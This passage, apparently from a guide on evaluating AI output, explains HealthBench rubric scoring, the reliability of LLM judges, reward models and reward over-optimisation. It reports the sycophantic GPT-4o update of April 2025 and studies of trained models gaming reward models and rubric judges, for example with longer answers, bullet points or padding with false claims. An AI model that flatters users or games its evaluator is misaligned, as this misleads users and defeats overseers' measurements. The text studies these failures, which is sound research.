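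A criterion for something good carries up to 10 points, and a criterion for something bad carries down to −10. A language model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the reply and decides whether the reply meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

score for one conversation = total points of the criteria met / total of all the positive points

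The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. If the average falls below zero, it counts as zero.

### One conversation worked through

Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The rubric has six criteria, and its positive points add up to 22. The first reply in this table is the guide's own example, and the other two are variations on it:

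| Criterion | Points | Full reply | Full reply plus an invented fact | Accurate but short reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends asking a professional about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
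| Total | | 22 | 14 | 9 |
| Score (total / 22) | | 100% | 64% | 41% |

A reply that did nothing but invent clinical information would score −8/22, or −36%. Negative scores stay in the average, so a harmful reply lowers it more than a useless one does.

### What the scores mean

OpenAI reported scores of 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for the later o3. In December 2025, Inspect Evals ran 250 of the conversations with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, as the grader. GPT-5.1 and o3 both scored about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 42%, each with a standard error of about two points. o3 scored about ten points lower than in OpenAI's results, which suggests that scores from different graders and samples may not be comparable. All of these models are now at least a year old.

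Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%. With help from OpenAI's April 2025 models, they scored 48%, about the same as the models alone. The largest group of criteria rewards completeness, and a doctor typing a reply probably covers fewer points than a model does, so the 13% score doesn't mean that doctors give bad advice.

A reply can also score low despite getting the most important thing right. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on writing rubrics automatically, reproduces a HealthBench conversation about a friend who has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. The user asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both told the user to call emergency services immediately and to use an EpiPen if the friend had one. Their replies scored 21% and 34% on the physicians' rubric. HealthBench scores are useful for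 ranking models, but they don't measure the share of replies that a doctor would consider safe.

In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on the test even when they had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built both the test and the product, and the result depends on what the rubrics reward.

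### How well GPT-4.1 and the physicians agreed

OpenAI tested the grader on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were important. For each case, usually two physicians decided whether a reply met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases.

GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians, measured by *macro F1*, was 0.709. F1 for "met" is high when the grader finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met and few of its own "met" verdicts are wrong. Macro F1 averages this with the same measure for "not met". The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

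Suppose a grader assesses 100 criteria, of which 77 are met. If it correctly marks 68 of those 77 as met and 12 of the other 23 as unmet, its macro F1 is 0.709. It is right 80% of the time and has a true pass rate of 88%, but its false pass rate is 48%. GPT-4.1's errors may have been divided differently between met and unmet criteria. That division matters to anyone using the model to detect faults, but it can't be determined from macro F1 alone.

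By the same measure, the physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. If every case has a right answer and two physicians miss it independently and equally often, each must be wrong about 13% of the time for them to disagree that often (2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.225). A perfect grader would then appear to be wrong 13% of the time when compared with one of them. If the physicians also share some mistakes, their real error rate is higher.

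Removing seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few eccentric graders did not cause it. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded (28.0% of cases) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). When the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, so real medical ambiguity had almost no effect.

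Benchmark designers could add the missing facts, but real patients leave things out, and HealthBench tests whether models notice the gaps. Missing information also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement between physicians. Much of the rest could come from carelessness or differences of opinion, but nobody can tell which because no physician graded the same case twice.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared groups of 90 and 45 physicians and also found substantial but uneven agreement. Difficult cases included replies that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

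One expert's verdict is therefore weak ground truth on borderline criteria. A builder can have two experts label the same sample and report the grader's accuracy separately for the cases where the experts agree.

### Why narrow criteria help

A judge needs only to read carefully to answer "Does the reply tell the user to call an ambulance?", because the physician who wrote the criterion has already supplied the medical knowledge. To answer "Is this good medical advice?", the judge would have to know the medicine, decide what matters and combine everything into one verdict.

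In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. They used three graders of different strength and three kinds of rubric, from one generic list to highly specific criteria for each question. The stronger graders did much better than the weaker ones with the generic list, but the gap narrowed with specific criteria.

The criteria that helped were mostly those that checked particular facts. When Farrow and colleagues removed these from the most specific rubrics, ties between correct and incorrect answers rose from 3.6% to 39% on the hardest pairs. The chance of the correct answer scoring higher, counting ties as half, fell from 79% to 66%. Even 79% is modest, given that the model that wrote those rubrics had information about the correct answers.

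A rubric written as a list of short sentences can still be vague. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that leaves the real decision to the judge.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A grader can apply a rubric perfectly and still pass a dangerous reply if the rubric's writers did not anticipate the danger. To find out how often this happens, Farrow and colleagues had a model plant single errors in otherwise unchanged replies. The model did not see the rubric. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, then checked 117 of the altered replies. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

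The planted errors often left the score unchanged on both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. In one example, a reply with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe version. The rubrics caught errors best when a criterion checked the fact that the error had changed, and worst when the error added something unexpected, such as a further diagnosis. Because the errors were planted, the study doesn't measure how often real replies contain such mistakes.

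Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but it also led the grader to flag some of the original replies. A catch-all penalty like "Invents clinical information" covers errors that nobody anticipated. But to apply it, the judge must check every statement in the reply from its own knowledge, which narrow criteria were meant to make unnecessary. Farrow and colleagues had some success with a separate check that looks up claims in reference material.

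### Weights, wording and good answers that lose points

In the insulin example, the full reply with an invented fact scores 64% and the accurate but short reply scores 41%. That order may be right if the invented fact is harmless, but it is clearly wrong if the fact is a dangerous dose of insulin, and the penalty is eight points either way. FrontierCode avoids this problem by giving zero to any patch that fails a blocker.

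Giving every criterion the same weight is also a choice. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), by Yang, Pan and colleagues, a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Yang, Pan and colleagues instead have a language model judge which criterion in each pair matters more, and calculate the weights from those judgments. They report more accurate scores than with equal weights on six benchmarks. However, the model's judgments may differ from a doctor's.

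The wording of a criterion can change a reply's score even when the total points available stay the same. Suppose a criterion gives six points for mentioning "at least one of" three warning signs. A reply that mentions one sign gets all six points. If the rubric's writer splits the criterion into three worth two points each, the same reply gets two. If the original criterion instead requires "all of the following", a reply that mentions two signs gets no points before the split and four after it.

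*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) made such splits in HealthBench Professional and regraded the same replies. In the conversations affected, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 19 points. The ranking of six models did not change. The experiment does not show that the original scoring was wrong. For example, if any one of three drugs would be suitable, a doctor who names one deserves full credit.

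Rubrics can also penalise good answers that their writers didn't foresee. Dixit and Hosseini used five language models to look for faults in the rubrics. By majority vote, the models flagged 56% of the criteria as too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing, and the rubrics for 89% of the conversations as incomplete. But they agreed only slightly on which criteria and rubrics were at fault, so these rates are too uncertain to use as measurements. They agreed closely on whether a reply met a criterion, which suggests that applying a rubric is a much better-defined task for them than criticising one.

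### RuVerBench and long outputs

A grader can read a health reply quickly, but a coding agent's record of its work can be as long as a book. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on longer material with their benchmark, RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an output with one criterion. The outputs include research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and coding records, which average about 49,000.

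Two groups labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. Peng and colleagues scored the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met criteria that a model accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
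|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best models come close to the human annotators. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, is adequate for the reports but much weaker on the coding records. These criteria were also clearer than many in medicine, because Peng and colleagues had removed the ambiguous ones. A team whose rubric asks whether a reply is "appropriate" can expect models to do worse.

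Peng and colleagues then tried three changes with six models on a fifth of the benchmark, which leaves only about 170 coding items.

The first change was a stricter prompt. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, which fits the researchers' conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. But it lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six models, by 9.2 points. A prompt that helps one grader can therefore harm another, so it needs testing even when the grader is a strong model.

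Checking several criteria in one call saves money, since a ten-criterion rubric otherwise takes ten calls. Combining criteria made little difference to accuracy on research reports. However, every model lost accuracy on coding records once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The evidence for each criterion is scattered across a long record, and the model has to find the evidence for all the criteria at once.

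A majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same model helped, especially on coding, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Combining votes from different models may be more useful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes. On average, 16% of their errors overlapped on research reports and 21% on coding.

### A stable grader can be wrong

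Tkachenko and colleagues measured how consistent and how accurate GPT-5 mini was as a grader. It judged the same criteria eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of them. To check its accuracy, they compared its verdicts with those of experts on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a criterion from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as finance and physics.

Agreement with the experts was much lower, with a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.581. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

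kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a subset of 367 pairs, GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts 72.5% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and its kappa was 0.455. People without the relevant expertise agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time.

If a team reruns this grader and gets the same result, the grader is consistent but may still be wrong. Voting across repeated runs would then waste money, because a vote changes the result only when the runs differ.

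Consistent graders can also differ from one another in strictness. Tkachenko and colleagues had three models score the same HealthBench answers from a small model they had trained. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which they had also used as the grader in training, gave an average of 74%, GPT-5 mini 68% and Claude Sonnet 5 57%. But all three scored this model about three points higher than one trained with different rubrics. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), by contrast, replacing GPT-4.1 with o3 as the grader barely changed the scores. A team can avoid the problem by using the same grader for every version it compares and rescoring the old versions whenever it changes grader.

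### Rubrics that models write

The method that Tkachenko and colleagues propose, Rubricon, has a language model write the rubric. It starts with sample answers to the task from a strong model and a weak one, and proceeds in three stages:

1. The model writes five draft rubrics. Rubricon keeps the draft whose criteria the strong model's answers meet most often relative to the weak model's.
2. The model adds missing criteria. It takes some from the other drafts and some from the task's instructions. It also writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might miss, and an answer that meets every criterion, then looks for remaining faults in each.
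3. Rubricon removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy.

The second and third stages then run again. In the peanut conversation, the third stage removed a criterion that the reply should not reassure the user that the friend could safely stay at home. A reply that said nothing useful would have met that criterion.

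Tkachenko and colleagues tested the method by ranking answers from eight other models with both the generated and the expert rubrics. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rubricon reached 0.39 on HealthBench and 0.43 on average over four benchmarks, compared with 0.37 and 0.39 for the best alternative. The generated rubrics still rank the answers quite differently from the expert rubrics. The method also assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, so it may reward habits of that model that are unrelated to quality. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

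Two experts' rubrics do not produce the same ranking either. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had pairs of clinicians write separate rubrics for 823 medical cases. The rubrics were for judging notes written by Hyperscribe, a product that turns recorded consultations into updates to a patient's chart. Before writing a rubric, each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the best note outscored the worst in every combination of three scoring runs, a test any team can copy with little effort.

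For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, rubrics by two clinicians ranked notes more similarly than rubrics by a clinician and a model did (0.47–0.57 against 0.34–0.44 on Kendall's tau, another rank correlation). For the last three versions, a clinician's and the model's rubrics agreed as well as two clinicians' did, or slightly better (0.42–0.46 against 0.38–0.43). The gap closed mostly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. By then nearly all the notes were good, so there was little difference between them to rank.

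A clinician needed about 18 minutes for each accepted rubric, which comes to $29.50 at $100 an hour, while OpenAI's o3 wrote 823 rubrics for about $14, or two cents each. The study used only about half of the accepted rubrics, so each one it used cost about $56. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study. It recommends using model-written rubrics for broad coverage and clinicians' rubrics to check them.

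At $29.50 each, expert-written rubrics for 5,000 conversations would cost nearly $150,000, while model-written ones would cost about $100. HealthBench's rubrics are about twice as long as those in Shah and colleagues' study, so the actual difference would probably be larger.

The refund shop can avoid most of this expense because one policy covers every email. Its staff can write a single rubric in an afternoon and reuse it for new emails, whereas a HealthBench rubric works only for its own conversation. However, the shop's judge has more to do, because a rubric for all emails can only require the correct amount, and the judge has to work out what that is. A rubric written just for the leaking kettle email could require the reply to offer $40.

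## Reward models and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A rubric only works if somebody can put the standard into words. Staff at the refund shop may agree that one apology sounds sincere and another doesn't, yet be unable to write a criterion for sincerity. A reward model doesn't need a written standard because it learns from the choices people make between pairs of answers. AI companies use reward models mainly to train language models, and most of what researchers know about the faults of reward models comes from that use.

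### Learning a score from pairs

Developers usually start with a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number, *r*, for each answer to a request. Training adjusts these numbers until they predict people's choices. The standard formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also use in *RewardBench 2* (2025), comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

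The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Suppose the model scores two replies about the leaking kettle. Reply A, which apologises and confirms the $40, gets 1.2. Reply B, which opens with a paragraph of policy, gets 0.4. From the difference of 0.8, the model assigns a 69% probability to staff choosing A. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the reply staff actually choose. If they choose A, the penalty is 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If they choose B, the penalty is 1.17, and training shifts the scores in the opposite direction about twice as strongly.

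The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change it. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that a reply is good enough to send. People also compare only replies to the same email, so the training data don't include any comparisons between replies to different emails. To use a reward model as a guardrail, the shop would have to choose a cut-off using replies that staff had already labelled good or bad.

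### Data, labour and upkeep

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Newer base models may need fewer comparisons, but staff would not choose as consistently as the labels in that experiment, which were perfectly consistent. At two minutes per comparison, 2,000 comparisons would take staff about 67 hours, and the 90,000 in the main experiments would take 3,000 hours.

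Training a reward model on more comparisons improves it, but with diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The quality of the answers these models selected rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. They collected 300 comparisons for each prompt, so the curve may differ for a team that spreads its comparisons over more prompts.

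A reward model also goes out of date. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, it can update an LLM judge by editing one line of the prompt, but a reward model would go on favouring replies that state the old rule until staff compared new replies and someone retrained it. Its scores can also become less reliable when the shop changes the model that writes the replies, since the new replies may be unlike any that staff compared. Staff would have to keep labelling fresh samples to notice either problem.

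### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

To train a language model with an evaluator, developers have the model write answers, use the evaluator to score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is called *reinforcement learning*, and the scores are called rewards. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

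On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

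The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike in the paired comparisons described above, users rate one answer without seeing an alternative. OpenAI did not say whether it trained a separate reward model on the thumbs ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The company gave the users' reaction more weight than the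 testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on the new signal because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If training teaches a model to get more thumbs up, a test that counts them will show an improvement whether or not the answers are better. The refund shop would have the same problem if it used customer ratings. Customers may well rate an undeserved refund above a correct refusal, so training on their ratings would teach the model to grant undeserved refunds, and a trial that measured ratings would show this as an improvement.

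### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI knew first-hand what it had changed, which tests it had run, what the testers had said and when it withdrew the update, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. In its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, dated 2 May, it more cautiously offered an "early assessment" that the changes "may have played a part" in combination. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

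The new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal is a plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI did not demonstrate this. To do so, it would have had to train the model with and without the signal and measure sycophancy in both versions. It reported no such comparison and gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the update was.

Invented numbers can show how the proposed mechanism would work. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If feedback has 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training now favors the flattering answer, even though each signal's scores are unchanged. Several small additions could together cause the same reversal, even if each looked harmless alone.

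OpenAI then changed its release rules:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only testers' impressions.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and lists their known limitations.

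Letting testers' impressions block a launch is the most useful of these changes, because a sycophancy test covers only the fault OpenAI now knows about. But the testers then become an evaluator with unknown error rates. OpenAI did not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened with most updates, overruling them in April was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

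### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits an LLM judge's score into three parts, and the same split works for a reward model:

score = real quality + bias + noise

Noise makes high scores misleading but does not make them harmful. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

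variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but choosing the higher-scoring answer still helps.

Bias in a reward model can do damage because a model trained on its scores can learn to produce whatever the bias favours. Suppose the replies the shop's staff compared were 50 to 200 words long, and the longer ones were usually better because they answered more of the customer's questions. The reward model may learn that length is good. Training then pushes replies to 400 or 600 words, far longer than any the staff compared, and the score keeps rising while the replies get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers call the result *over-optimisation* or *reward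 hacking*.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed to know the real quality of a great many answers. Human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the real quality. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

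They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

- with best-of-n: *d* × (*α* − *βd*)
- with reinforcement learning: *d* × (*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* describes the early improvement and *β* describes how quickly further optimisation undoes it. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1 when *d* is 2. The gain falls back to 0 when *d* is 4, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original model's. The small reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show the decline.

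Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and that form still fit at 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early. The experiment could not capture errors that the gold model shared with the smaller reward models, or cases where human raters choose an answer that only looks good, as ChatGPT's users may have done.

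Later work suggests that the decline also occurs in training methods that learn directly from preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their simplified mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows with

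√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising *K* by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, fit the predicted dependence on *M* well. For the smallest reward models they could not distinguish it from growth with plain log *M*, but either way the returns from more data diminish quickly.

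### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Developers need a full training run to observe over-optimisation, so they would like a quick test that identifies good reward models beforehand. The benchmark RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is correct, so random scoring would rank the correct answer first 25% of the time. Five groups of prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Prompts in a sixth group have several correct answers, and test whether the reward model scores them all above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer.

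In 2025 a Skywork reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the top score, 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5%. The Skywork model was right on only 66.3% of the precise instructions, which a unit test can often check without error.

Malik and colleagues then compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in use. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for that purpose.

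Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to training than to picking answers. The team trained a language model with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores went with worse results, but reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. The scores probably predict training less well because training moves the language model towards new kinds of answer that the benchmark never tested, while picking an answer uses only what the model already writes.

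In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues compared two models that give reasons before choosing the better of two answers. On a version of RewardBench 2 with two answers per question, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5%. When they trained a language model with each as the evaluator, the reward rose steadily in both cases, but the language model improved with Qwen3-14B and its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

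RRM-32B made the right choice for the wrong reasons more often than Qwen3-14B did. Among RRM-32B's correct choices on RewardBench 2, 36.7% had reasons that did not match the reference reasons, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. An evaluator correctly picks the more sympathetic answer, but does so because that answer has bullet points. A language model trained against this evaluator can learn to use bullet points instead of expressing sympathy.

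Across the evaluators that Lai and colleagues tested in training, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.38 with the trained models' performance. The correlation rose to 0.92 when a choice counted as correct only if the evaluator's reasons matched a set of reference reasons. However, Lai and colleagues tested only a handful of evaluators, several of them their own, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the evaluators' reasons matched them.

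Other studies found that general accuracy predicts training results poorly. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the reward models that scored best on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results in training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model exploited a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers, while length stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, though some do no harm in training. Weighting errors by harm usually improved predictions of training results, but the predictions could still be weak.

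A benchmark closer to a reward model's intended use can better predict the results of using it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models and assessed the trained models' cultural awareness. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on a cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores match results in both selection and training more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

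### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also train a language model without a reward model, using scores from a judge with a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average, and marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

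Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, then wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o mini scored them, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the 16. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up fixed weights. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, this improved the score by up to 31% on HealthBench and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

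A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
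| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Using only a reference answer produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. HealthBench also gives an advantage to training with rubrics because it scores answers with rubrics too, and in the main comparison GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing.

That overlap matters because GPT-4o mini was easy to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained similar models with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics. At each stage, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

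With GPT-4o mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with GPT-4o mini improved on HealthBench until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores GPT-4o mini gave it kept rising. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or made a related point instead of the right one.

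Better judging solved only part of the problem. Three judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including certain content, while under 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding a fault. A model can therefore earn most of the points by adding material, and the answers did get longer and include more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a different balance of criteria would prevent this, and they used no human judges for the overall comparison.

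Several newer methods try to make a rubric harder to exploit:

- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubrics and repairs them before training starts.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each step. Dropping 30–50% worked best, and raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on a hard part of HealthBench and 7% on a research test.
- Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half of the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model compares answers in pairs.

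Motwani and colleagues have the strongest evidence because they used human judges as well as a model. People comparing short fiction preferred their trained model's output to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric. Their model was still improving after 1,000 steps, whereas the fixed-rubric model levelled off within a few hundred.

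A fixed check can also grade the parts of an answer that are definitely right or wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining such checks with rubric scores worked better than using either alone.

### When a team that trains no models needs one

Most teams that build on someone else's language model have no reason to train a reward model. At the refund shop, the policy already defines a correct decision, and an LLM judge can read it. A reward model would have to infer the policy from thousands of comparisons and would still give no reasons for its scores.

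A reward model is worth considering when staff agree on which answers are better but cannot write down why, when the standard is stable, and when other work has already produced comparisons. For example, if staff have spent a year choosing between two drafts of every reply, the shop has its training data. It also helps if the volume is large enough to make an LLM judge too slow or expensive, since a small reward model can score an answer without writing any text. The safest use is to rank a few drafts of the same reply after unit tests have removed those with the wrong amount, because the ranking does not need a cut-off and no model is being trained against the score.

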